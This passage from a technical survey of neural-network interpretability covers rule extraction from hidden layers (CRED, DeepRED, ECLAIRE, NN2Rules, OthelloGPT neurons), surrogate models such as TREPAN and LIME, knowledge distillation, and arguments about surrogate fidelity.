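- if $h_2 > 0.5$ and $h_1 \le 0.6$, the class is 1;
- if $h_2 > 0.5$ and $h_1 > 0.6$, the class is 2.

Only one path leads to class 1, so class 1 has a single rule with two conditions.

The second step expresses those conditions in terms of the network's inputs. For each condition, CRED labels every training example by whether the condition holds, then fits a new tree to these labels with the inputs as attributes. In the example, the tree for $h_2 > 0.5$ uses a number $i_0$ and a category $i_1$. The condition holds if $i_0 > 0.5$. Otherwise, it holds when $i_1$ is a or b and fails when $i_1$ is c. This gives three rules for when the condition holds, since a and b count separately. The condition $h_1 \le 0.6$ has its own tree, and substituting both sets of rules removes the hidden units from the rule for class 1. If the second tree gave two rules, class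 1 would have 3 × 2 = 6 rules.

Each of these CRED trees predicts only which side of a threshold a unit's activation falls on, using a threshold from the first tree, whereas Setiono's subnetworks predict which of several clusters the activation falls into. CRED doesn't explain units that the first tree never tests. This saves work, but the trees cover only the part of a unit's behaviour that the output rules use, which can be much less than the whole.

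CRED also shortened its rule sets by generalising rules, according to *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017). Given two rules for the same class, it kept the looser condition on each attribute they shared and dropped all other conditions. For example, "$a \le 0.3$, $b > 4$ and $c > 2$" and "$a \le 0.2$, $b > 3$ and $d > 2$" became "$a \le 0.3$ and $b > 3$". The new rule also covers cases that neither old rule covered. In preliminary experiments, González and colleagues found this too aggressive for deep networks.

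### DeepRED: the same steps through several layers

Zilke and colleagues published DeepRED in 2016 to extend CRED to any number of hidden layers. For each output class, it proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a tree that predicts the class from the activations of the last hidden layer, and read off the rules.
2. List the distinct threshold conditions in those rules. For each one, fit a tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
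3. Repeat step 2 for the conditions in the new trees, until the trees test only network inputs.
4. Merge the rules from the top down, replacing each condition with the rules that explain it. Delete impossible rules, such as one that requires both $i_1 < 0.1$ and $i_1 > 0.2$, and redundant conditions.

Zilke and colleagues tested it on five networks with two-class tasks. Two were trained on real data and two on artificial data. They built the fifth by hand to compute parity, that is, whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on.

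| Network | Task | Layer sizes, from inputs to outputs | Accuracy on test data | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten 1 or another digit | 784-10-5-2 | 98.8% | 4 of 21 |
| letter | letter recognition, reduced to two classes | 16-40-30-26 | 97.3% | 26 of 36 |
| artif-I | artificial rules that compare attributes | 5-10-5-2 | 99.4% | 11 of 36 |
| artif-II | artificial rules, mostly simple thresholds | 5-10-5-2 | 99.0% | 23 of 36 |
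| XOR | parity of eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 100% | 12 of 12 |

The runs differed in tree size, the amount of data and whether Zilke and colleagues first removed inputs with little effect on the network's accuracy. Of the 141 runs, 54 exceeded the 10,000-megabyte memory limit and 11 took longer than 24 hours. Memory usually ran out during merging, when the first two layers had produced many rules. On MNIST, DeepRED produced rules only after they removed these inputs.

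The pedagogical baseline was a C4.5 tree that learned the network's predicted classes directly from the inputs. Using the hidden layers helped on one of the two artificial tasks, artif-I, where one way to belong to class 1 is to have $x_3 > x_4$, $x_4 > x_5$ and $x_2 > 0$. A tree that tests one attribute at a time can only approximate a comparison between two attributes, with a staircase of thresholds. DeepRED's best rules for this task had higher fidelity than the baseline's and far fewer conditions. In artif-II, the condition $x_5 > 0.8$ replaces those comparisons, and the baseline did much better than DeepRED in both fidelity and size. The rule sets that Zilke and colleagues plot for these two tasks all have fidelities above 85% and at most about 300 conditions.

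On the artif-II and letter recognition datasets, DeepRED's fidelity often fell when it received more training examples. Zilke and colleagues did not establish why.

### Parity and the growth of merged rules

The parity network splits its inputs into four pairs and applies an XOR step to each pair to check whether exactly one of the two inputs is on. Two more XOR steps combine the four results in the same way, and a seventh combines the last two. When the rules are written layer by layer, each step needs only two. The result is on if the first item is on and the second is off, or if the first is off and the second is on. If the rules can use "not" for the opposite result, 14 rules with two conditions each describe all seven steps.

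The most accurate rules from DeepRED have 1,024 conditions in total, which matches 128 rules with eight conditions each. This number follows from the seven steps. The top step has 2 rules with two conditions each. Each of those conditions has two rules that can replace it, so each top rule becomes 2 × 2 = 4 rules, for a total of 8 rules with four conditions each. In the next substitution, each condition again has two alternatives, so each of the 8 rules becomes $2^4 = 16$ rules, for a total of 128.

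In general, if a rule has $k$ conditions and $N_j$ rules explain the $j$-th of them, one substitution turns it into

$$N_1 \times N_2 \times \dots \times N_k$$

rules. The new rules are also longer, so the next substitution multiplies more factors. For parity with $n$ inputs, the result is $2^{n-1}$ rules with $n$ conditions each. With 16 inputs that is 32,768 rules and more than half a million conditions, while the layered description grows from seven steps to 15.

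Simplifying the merged rules cannot shorten this list. If a conjunctive rule leaves out one of the eight inputs, flipping that input changes the parity but not whether the rule applies, so the rule covers both classes. Every correct rule must therefore mention all eight inputs, so it covers exactly one combination of their values. The length comes from describing parity as a flat list of rules about the inputs.

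C4.5 fails because of the same property. Any seven inputs carry no information about the class without the eighth, so a tree fitted to some of the combinations cannot generalise to the rest. This baseline never did better than chance. DeepRED received 150 of the 256 combinations and produced rules that classified all the others correctly. Its trees only have to learn small steps, so the training data must contain every relevant combination for each step, but not every combination of all eight inputs. Zilke and colleagues point out that with four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 could be enough, because they contain all combinations of the first pair and of the second. This is a best case, because the third input is always the opposite of the first in those examples, and a tree could just as well split on the wrong one.

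A year later, González and colleagues found that this success depended on the hand-built network, whose units were designed to match the steps. They trained fully connected networks of the same shape on parity and extracted rules from part of the data. The rules were right on at most half of the unseen input combinations. Most of the logic in these trained networks was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where the rules depended on most of the inputs and overfitted the examples.

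They then retrained networks to make them easier to explain, using one procedure that removed connections and another that pushed activations towards the ends of their range. They tested this on networks that had learned 20 Boolean functions, of which 19 were random combinations of "and", "or" and "not" and one was parity. Without retraining, DeepRED's rules were not significantly better than plain C4.5 on unseen input combinations when half or fewer of the combinations were available. After connections were removed, the rules were significantly better, for example on 16 of the 20 functions when a quarter of the input combinations were available. Accuracy on parity remained at 50% or below.

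One of their examples shows how retraining changes the rules. The function is true if $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ are all on, or if $x_2$ is on and $x_0$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are all off. In the original network, one first-layer condition stands for "$x_1$ and $x_3$", but instead of "$x_5$" there are nine conjunctions about two other units. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ are on, these nine conjunctions together reduce to $x_5$, so the merged rules are correct even though no condition on a single unit means "$x_5$". In the retrained network, one unit represents $x_5$, and a single second-layer unit covers both parts of the function, with very low values for the first and high values for the second. These rules are much easier to follow, but they describe the retrained network rather than the original.

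### ECLAIRE and other ways to avoid the multiplication

Merging takes little computation if it covers only one example at a time. Wang, Wang and Tang (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method*, round every activation to 0 or 1, fit one tree to each unit and link the trees in the same layers as the network. An example follows a single path through each tree, so tracing its result back to the inputs gives one conjunction, however many layers there are. For parity this would be one rule with eight conditions. The rule explains only one prediction, so understanding the whole network still requires reading the linked trees.

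*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that treats each hidden layer separately and still produces rules for the whole network.

1. Fit a tree that predicts the network's output class from the activations of the layer, and turn it into rules.
2. For each rule, take the entire premise, such as "$h_2 > 0.5$ and $h_1 \le 0.6$", and record for every training example whether it is true.
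3. Fit a tree that predicts this truth value directly from the network's inputs. Every path that ends in "true" becomes a rule for the class that the original rule named.
4. Pool the rules from all hidden layers and let them vote on each new input.

In CRED's example, DeepRED would fit one tree to each of the two conditions and multiply the results. ECLAIRE fits a single tree to both conditions together. If two premises lead to $N_1$ and $N_2$ rules, ECLAIRE produces $N_1 + N_2$ rules in total. When C5.0, C4.5's successor, learns the trees, ECLAIRE's running time grows with the number of layers, the number of units in the widest layer and the cube of the number of training examples, while DeepRED's grows exponentially.

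The resulting rules don't explain the network step by step. They express a premise about the fifth layer directly in terms of the inputs and contain nothing about the four layers in between. The layers act as several alternative descriptions of the same data, and the 2021 paper compares this to a random forest, in which many trees vote. On a network with five hidden layers, using only every third layer roughly halved the number of rules with very little loss of fidelity. If the rules described what each layer contributes, skipping layers would probably have reduced fidelity more.

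ECLAIRE would probably also lose DeepRED's advantage on eight-input parity. The conditions in the parity network's last hidden layer depend on all eight inputs, so a tree that predicts them directly from the inputs would have to learn something almost as hard as parity.

The 2021 paper compares ECLAIRE on six tasks with three other methods that extract rules from the network, and with C5.0 rules learned directly from the true labels. The first of the three, the output-only tree, is a C5.0 tree fitted to the network's outputs. The second is a variant of DeepRED that uses C5.0 instead of C4.5. The third, REM-D, also uses C5.0 but substitutes rules as soon as it extracts them, to save memory. The table shows average fidelity for the four extraction methods over five splits of the data, with the average number of rules in brackets.

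| Task | Output-only tree | DeepRED variant | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs out of ten | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) |
| Gamma rays | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
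| Neutrinos | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letters, 26 classes | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

The first task is an easier version of parity. Each example is ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the class is the XOR of the first two after rounding. Neither number predicts the class on its own, so the output-only tree made no splits and gave every example the same class. All three methods that use the hidden layers did far better. ECLAIRE's rules also rarely used the eight irrelevant numbers, while many of the other two methods' rules did.

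The merged rule sets varied widely in size. On the XOR task, the DeepRED variant averaged 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of about 16,000. The 2021 paper attributes this to decision trees being sensitive to small changes in their training data. A few extra paths in a tree add only a few rules to ECLAIRE's set, but they multiply the size of DeepRED's.

Outside the XOR task, the case for using the hidden layers is weaker. On the two medical and two physics tasks, ECLAIRE has at most two percentage points higher fidelity than the output-only tree and needs two to ten times as many rules. In the tissue-type task, 91.3% of patients have the same type, so always predicting that type would be more accurate than any of the four rule sets. The experimenters also chose each method's tree-size setting by its performance on the test data, which makes all of these figures somewhat optimistic.

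On letter recognition, ECLAIRE did worse than the output-only tree, and the DeepRED variant and REM-D did about as well as guessing among 26 letters. These two methods needed extreme limits on tree size to finish within six hours. The experimenters suspected that when there are many classes, few examples satisfy any one premise, so C5.0 has to learn from very unbalanced data. Replacing C5.0 with CART, another tree learner, raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 85.3% with 3,706 rules, but it also raised the output-only tree's fidelity to 85.2% with 1,094 rules. The DeepRED variant reached only 9.0%. A version of ECLAIRE that treats the inputs as an additional layer had the highest fidelity, 88.8%, and used about 4,800 rules.

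### Differences between layers

All these methods assume that rules can describe every layer they pass through. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested this one layer at a time with their M-of-N search. In a small network for rating cars, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, their rules agreed with the first layer's units about 90% of the time and with the second layer's more than 98% of the time. A slower search, which finds the best rule within set limits and isn't restricted to the M-of-N form, reached 93.4% and 99.4%. The first layer still scored lower, so their own search doesn't fully explain the gap between the layers.

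The activation function also affects how simple the rules can be. Two of the digit-recognition networks were trained end to end and differed only in that one had ReLU units and the other had tanh units, whose activations level off at −1 and 1. The lowest achievable error for each layer was about the same in both networks. But in the first three layers, the tanh network's rules could be made much simpler than the ReLU network's before the error rose noticeably. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect this is because levelling off leaves fewer inputs with a marginal influence on a unit.

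Rule extraction worked best on output layers. In convolutional networks for faces, digits and clothing, simple rules agreed with the output units 99.9%, 98.7% and 98.8% of the time. The clothing network's output layer takes input from 1,024 units, but since simple rules match it so closely, it must depend largely on a few of them for each class. Odense and d'Avila Garcez recommend using rules to explain such layers and other methods to explain the units that appear in the rules. They think rule extraction may never work as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic.

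### Exact rules

A rule set can also match a network perfectly, at least on small networks whose inputs are categories. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, compute such rules from the weights and fit no trees at all. Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. Its inputs say whether the tomato is red ($r$) or yellow ($y$), and whether it is small ($s$), medium ($m$) or big ($b$). There are two hidden units,

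$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4r + y + s + 2m + 2b - 5),$$
$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3r + 2y + 2s + 3m + 3b - 5),$$

and the network's answer is "ripe" if $n_1 + n_2 \ge 1$.

A tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so one input in each group is 1 and the others are 0. For red tomatoes, both formulas simplify to $m + b$. For yellow tomatoes, both units are 0, so the sum is $2(m + b)$ for red tomatoes and 0 for yellow ones. The network therefore classifies a tomato as ripe if it is red and either medium or big.

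NN2Rules represents each unit as a list of conditions on the inputs, each with a linear formula for the unit's activation, such as "if red, $m + b$". For each unit in the next layer, it finds where these conditions overlap, adds up the weighted formulas there, and works out when the sum is positive. This preserves the size of an activation, which earlier methods reduced to a few values or to whether it passed a threshold.

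Lal and Mithal applied the method to four networks with only nine hidden units each, in two layers of six and three. The full rule list for the positive class always agrees with the network. They also tried a shorter list containing only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Task | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of output-only tree |
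|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Car rating | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The income network's 12,802 rules are about seven times as many as the distinct positive examples in its training data. Part of the excess arises because, to combine rules quickly, NN2Rules always goes through the inputs in the same order, which breaks some general rules into many specific ones. Even so, these figures fit Thrun's doubt that accurate rule sets for arbitrary networks would also be compact.

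The short lists do not reliably reproduce the network's mistakes, though they otherwise look like a good compromise. On the test cases that the nursery network got wrong, the short list agreed with the network only 53.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the output-only tree. On the income network's mistakes, the short list did better than the tree, agreeing 98.2% of the time compared with 85.5%. The full list explains every mistake because it doesn't depend on which examples were in the training data.

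### Work since 2025

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, fit trees between layers much as DeepRED does, but leave out the merging step. Their output is a logic program in which the rules for each layer refer to conditions in the layer below, and "not" lets one condition cover both sides of a threshold. The rules for parity would stay small in this form. In their worked example, a network with hidden layers of four and two units learned the XOR of two inputs, and the top-level rules used one threshold on one of the two units in the last hidden layer. The rules did not use the other unit, and Trieu and Son propose using such findings to make networks smaller.

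Other methods do not fit trees layer by layer. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) combines pedagogical and decompositional steps, on the grounds that layerwise methods typically scale only to very small networks because their search space grows exponentially. That explanation does not fit ECLAIRE, which runs in polynomial time, although the largest network in its experiments had only 248 hidden units. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) obtains rules for convolutional networks that refer only to the inputs, by adding a fixed layer that rounds the inputs to a limited number of levels. *Bern2Edge* (2026) derives candidate rules from the shapes of the network's learned activation functions.

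The largest test of trees on single hidden units used OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a tree of depth four or less to each neuron in the network's MLP layers. The trees used the state of each square, the last move and the pieces it flipped, rather than the network's actual inputs. Earlier research had shown that a linear readout can recover the state of the board from the network's activations with more than 99% accuracy, so the network itself computes these facts. Trees fitted to the readouts performed about as well as trees fitted to the true board.

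In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a move becomes legal along a particular line. Singh and colleagues then replaced whole groups of well-explained neurons with their trees. The network's accuracy stayed high and the KL divergence low, but accuracy fell sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

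Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules identify what individual neurons do. For each square, they chose one pattern of pieces that makes a move there legal, used the trees to find the neurons that respond to it, and set those neurons to zero. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. Outside the central sixteen squares, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases with the chosen pattern and 7.9% of cases with a different one. The trees therefore identify relevant neurons, but in most positions the network still gives the move a substantial probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute to the network's predictions.

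More than half of the neurons in layer 5 still have no good tree. Some may need rules with five or more conditions, which a tree of depth four cannot express. Others may depend on continuous quantities or act only in combination with other neurons.

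## 2006 to 2021: imitating the whole network instead of its units

Pedagogical methods fit a new model only to a network's inputs and outputs, so the explanation does not have to grow with the number of hidden units. In the 1990s, this was a way to explain networks. From 2006, researchers used much the same procedure to make large models smaller and faster, and some of them later used it for explanation too.

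### TREPAN

The forerunner is TREPAN, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik published in 1995. It grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output class. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples near the bottom of a tree, because every split divides the data. TREPAN avoids this by generating random inputs and labeling them with the network. Before choosing a split, it adds inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the node being split, until it has at least 1,000 examples. It draws each attribute's value separately, so some of these inputs may combine values that never occur together in reality.

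The tree grows first where it can gain the most fidelity. TREPAN expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on them. A node with 10% of the inputs and 50% agreement (0.05) therefore comes before one with 40% of the inputs and 90% agreement (0.04). Each split is an M-of-N condition. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits and tested them on networks with one hidden layer.

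| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned from the true labels, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. We can also estimate from the table how many of the networks' mistakes the trees repeated, because with two classes, a tree and a network disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. On promoters the network was wrong 9.4% of the time, the tree 12.4%, and they disagreed 14.3% of the time, so both were wrong on about 3.75% of the examples. The tree repeated only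 about 40% of the network's mistakes. For the votes, the same calculation gives about 83%.

### Compression and distillation

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published their model compression method in 2006. According to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), they ran unlabelled data through an ensemble, a large model that combines the predictions of many models, and trained a small network on its scores instead of the true labels. Some of the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Training on the original labels could not produce small networks this accurate, even though they could evidently represent the more accurate function.

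Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed this into distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher". They treat a model's knowledge as the mapping it has learned from inputs to outputs, regardless of its weights. Part of that knowledge is in the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers. For example, given a picture of a BMW, a model assigns a very low probability to "garbage truck" and a far lower one to "carrot".

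These probabilities are often too small to affect training, so distillation enlarges them. If $v_i$ is the teacher's score for class $i$, its softened probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},$$

and the student's probabilities $q_i(T)$ come from its own scores in the same way. The student minimises

$$-(1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i(T) \ln q_i(T) \;-\; \alpha \ln q_y(1),$$

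where $y$ is the correct class and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the true labels, usually low.

Suppose a teacher gives an image of a 2 the scores 10, 4 and 1 for the classes 2, 3 and 7. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.9974, 0.0025 and 0.0001. At $T = 4$ they are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, which shows more clearly that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. A student with the scores 10, 1 and 4 is just as sure of the 2 but rates the image as more like a 7 than a 3, an error that can't be detected from the true label. The student's KL divergence from the teacher is 0.007 at $T = 1$ and 0.066 at $T = 4$, and multiplying the second by $T^2$ gives a penalty of 1.06. The factor is needed because the slopes that training follows shrink roughly as $1/T^2$. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to matching the scores themselves by least squares, as the earlier compression work did.

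Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher with two layers of 1,200 hidden units on handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at $T = 20$. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's bias against predicting 3, it recognised 98.6% of the test 3s, although it had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits.

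### Students that people can read

A student with 1,600 hidden units is no easier to understand than its teacher. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a more readable student. Like Thrun, they doubted that anyone could explain a deep network through individual units, because each unit's effect depends on all the others in its layer. They wanted a model with the same input-output behaviour that "works in a completely different way".

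In a soft decision tree, each inner node has a filter $w$, with one weight per input, and a bias $b$. The node sends an input $x$ to the right with probability $\sigma(\beta(x \cdot w + b))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how sharp the split is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Training adjusts all filters and leaves together, with a penalty on nodes that send nearly everything the same way. The prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach, and the filters on the path to that leaf are the explanation. In one tree for digits, a node that only has to separate 3s from 8s has a filter that responds to ink in the two gaps that would need to be closed to turn a 3 into an 8.

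On handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of those labels and a network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%. On letter recognition, the corresponding trees reached 78.0% and 81.0%, and an ensemble of networks reached 95.9%. Frosst and Hinton report accuracy, not fidelity, but the better letter tree and the ensemble must disagree on at least 14.9% of the test examples, because their accuracies differ by that much. The explanations are also long. Eight filters for images of 784 pixels contain 6,272 weights, which are readable only because they can be displayed as pictures.

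Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already taken another course, which was to explain one prediction at a time. Their method, LIME, divides an input $x$ into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It removes random selections of parts, records the model's output $f(z)$ for each altered input $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

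$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

$z'$ lists which parts remain, $D$ is the distance from the original input, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps $g$ short.

The unit $h$ from the first section shows what "local" means here. It equals $7x_1 + 3x_2$ wherever $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, and $8x_1 + 2x_2$ elsewhere. Fitting a linear surrogate close to (0.2, 0.8) would give the first formula, and fitting one close to (0.8, 0.2) would give the second. Each surrogate would match $h$ exactly in its own region but would not reveal that a different formula applies in the other.

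The fidelity of such a surrogate therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures fidelity by averaging the squared difference between surrogate and model over an explicitly chosen distribution of inputs, which need not be the one used for fitting. For $7x_1 + 3x_2$ the average is 0 on inputs near (0.2, 0.8) and 1/12 on inputs spread evenly over the square.

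Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME identifies what a model uses by applying it to classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The classifiers were decision trees and sparse linear models, which people can already read, so the result is weaker evidence about deep networks. The researchers also deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

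### Matching some of the inside

Two kinds of method lie between imitating outputs and explaining units. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted students that were deeper and thinner than their teachers, and these were hard to train on outputs alone. They therefore gave the student a "hint", the activations $u(x)$ of a middle layer of the teacher. A small extra model $r$ converts the student's middle layer $v(x)$ to the right size, and the first stage of training minimises

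$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(x) - r(v(x)) \rVert^2.$$

The next stage trains the whole student by ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a student with 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, compared with 90.18% for its teacher, which had 9 million. When Romero and colleagues trained the first half of the student on class labels instead of the hint, the full network failed to learn.

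A match at one layer is weak evidence that the two networks take the same steps before or after it. The student's eleventh layer learned to predict the teacher's second, so the student could take eleven steps to do what the teacher did in two. The final stage of training also drops the hint, so nothing then keeps the two layers aligned.

The explainer network is closer to the layer replacements of recent years, and its purpose is explanation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, attached a second network to an image classifier. It takes the activations of a middle layer and passes them along two tracks. One track has filters that should each respond to a single part of an object, such as an animal's head, and the other is an ordinary layer for textures and whatever else the parts miss. The explainer combines them as

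$$p \cdot x_{\text{parts}} + (1-p) \cdot x_{\text{ordinary}}$$

and uses the result to rebuild the activations of two later layers of the classifier. Its training balances three aims: accurate reconstruction, a large $p$, and filters that respond at one place in images of one kind of object and stay silent otherwise. Nobody labels the parts in advance.

In explainers for three VGG networks, about 80% to 96% of the signal came from the part filters, compared with 58% to 71% for AlexNet, an older network. When Zhang and colleagues fed the rebuilt activations back into classifiers for six kinds of animal, the error rate rose by 0.14 to 1.02 percentage points. The explainer's filters also activated at the same place on an animal more consistently than the classifier's own filters did.

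This is good evidence that part-like features can carry most of the information the later layers need, but weaker evidence that the classifier itself uses such features, because the training rewarded the explainer for finding them. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2018) adds a check that would help here. It splits a classifier's score into contributions from object parts, then removes the activations for a part and measures how much the score changes.

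### Students that disagree with their teachers

Distillation would be a poor basis for explanation if students did not compute the same function as their teachers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do in the most favourable case, where teacher and student have the same architecture. A perfect match is then possible, because the student could have the same weights as the teacher.

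With a small network on handwritten digits, the student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), they agreed on fewer than 80%, even after the experimenters added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many ways of varying the training images produced 86% agreement.

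Even these figures overstate how much the students learned from their teacher, because two accurate models agree on many inputs without having learned from each other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher and measured their agreement with the first teacher. It was often nearly as high as that of the first teacher's own students.

Too little data explains only part of the gap. More varied training images slightly improved agreement on test images but made it harder for students to match the teacher on the training images. Under the heaviest variation, a student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 60% of the images it was training on. The main obstacle was optimisation. In a simplified experiment with a ResNet-20, agreement on the training data rose from 79% after the usual 300 passes to 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then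 started students at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, training settled on a different, worse solution. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

Distillation can still produce accurate models. A student with its teacher's architecture can even become more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only because it doesn't copy the teacher exactly. However, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students that agreed more closely with their teachers also gained more accuracy from distillation, though fidelity was always below 100%.

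### Learning from a network or learning about it

Long before these experiments, Zhou had pointed out in *Rule Extraction* (2004) that fidelity and accuracy can be incompatible aims. When the network misclassifies an input, a rule can't give both the network's answer and the correct one. Rules with perfect fidelity can therefore be no more accurate than the network. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two projects. Rule extraction *using* networks treats the network as a tool for obtaining a good, readable classifier, so fidelity is irrelevant. Rule extraction *for* networks aims to understand the network, so accuracy is irrelevant, and rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they can't show how it works.

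Compression, distillation and FitNets belong to the first project, and the soft decision tree mostly does too. Frosst and Hinton used one to learn that games of Connect Four divide into those played at the edges of the board and those played in the centre, which is a finding about the game. LIME belongs to the second project, and TREPAN's evaluation serves both.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a faithful surrogate has captured what makes a network good. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Some had high fidelity but lacked the networks' advantage over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate can account for 95% of the variance in a network's output while everything the network learned beyond a linear relationship is in the remaining 5%.

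### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because a surrogate completely faithful to the original model would equal it, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin thinks that people who don't know when it is wrong can trust neither the surrogate nor the model.

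Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" and, where the stakes are high, replacing the black box with a readable model. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

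A surrogate can match a model's outputs exactly, so it is too strong to claim that a surrogate's outputs must be wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require a surrogate to equal the model on every input in a given domain, and the full rule lists of NN2Rules met that requirement. The argument against surrogates still has some force, because a list of thousands of rules is hardly an explanation. Two models can also differ even when their outputs are equal. The flat rules for parity give the same answers as the layered network, and someone might want both.

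Another weakness of the 90% argument is that anyone who has both models can run them on the case at hand and see whether they agree. That check doesn't help with the COMPAS problem, where the models give the same output for different reasons.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that surrogates are partly false and compares them to idealised models in science, which give understanding although they leave things out. It adds that a readable model trained on data is also a simplification, but of the world rather than of another model. This defence depends on users knowing where the surrogate departs from the original, which an overall fidelity score does not show. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that some critics regard any correspondence between a surrogate and the model's reasoning as chance, a stronger claim than Rudin's. LIME recovered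 the words that simple classifiers used, which is evidence against the critics' claim, at least for such classifiers.

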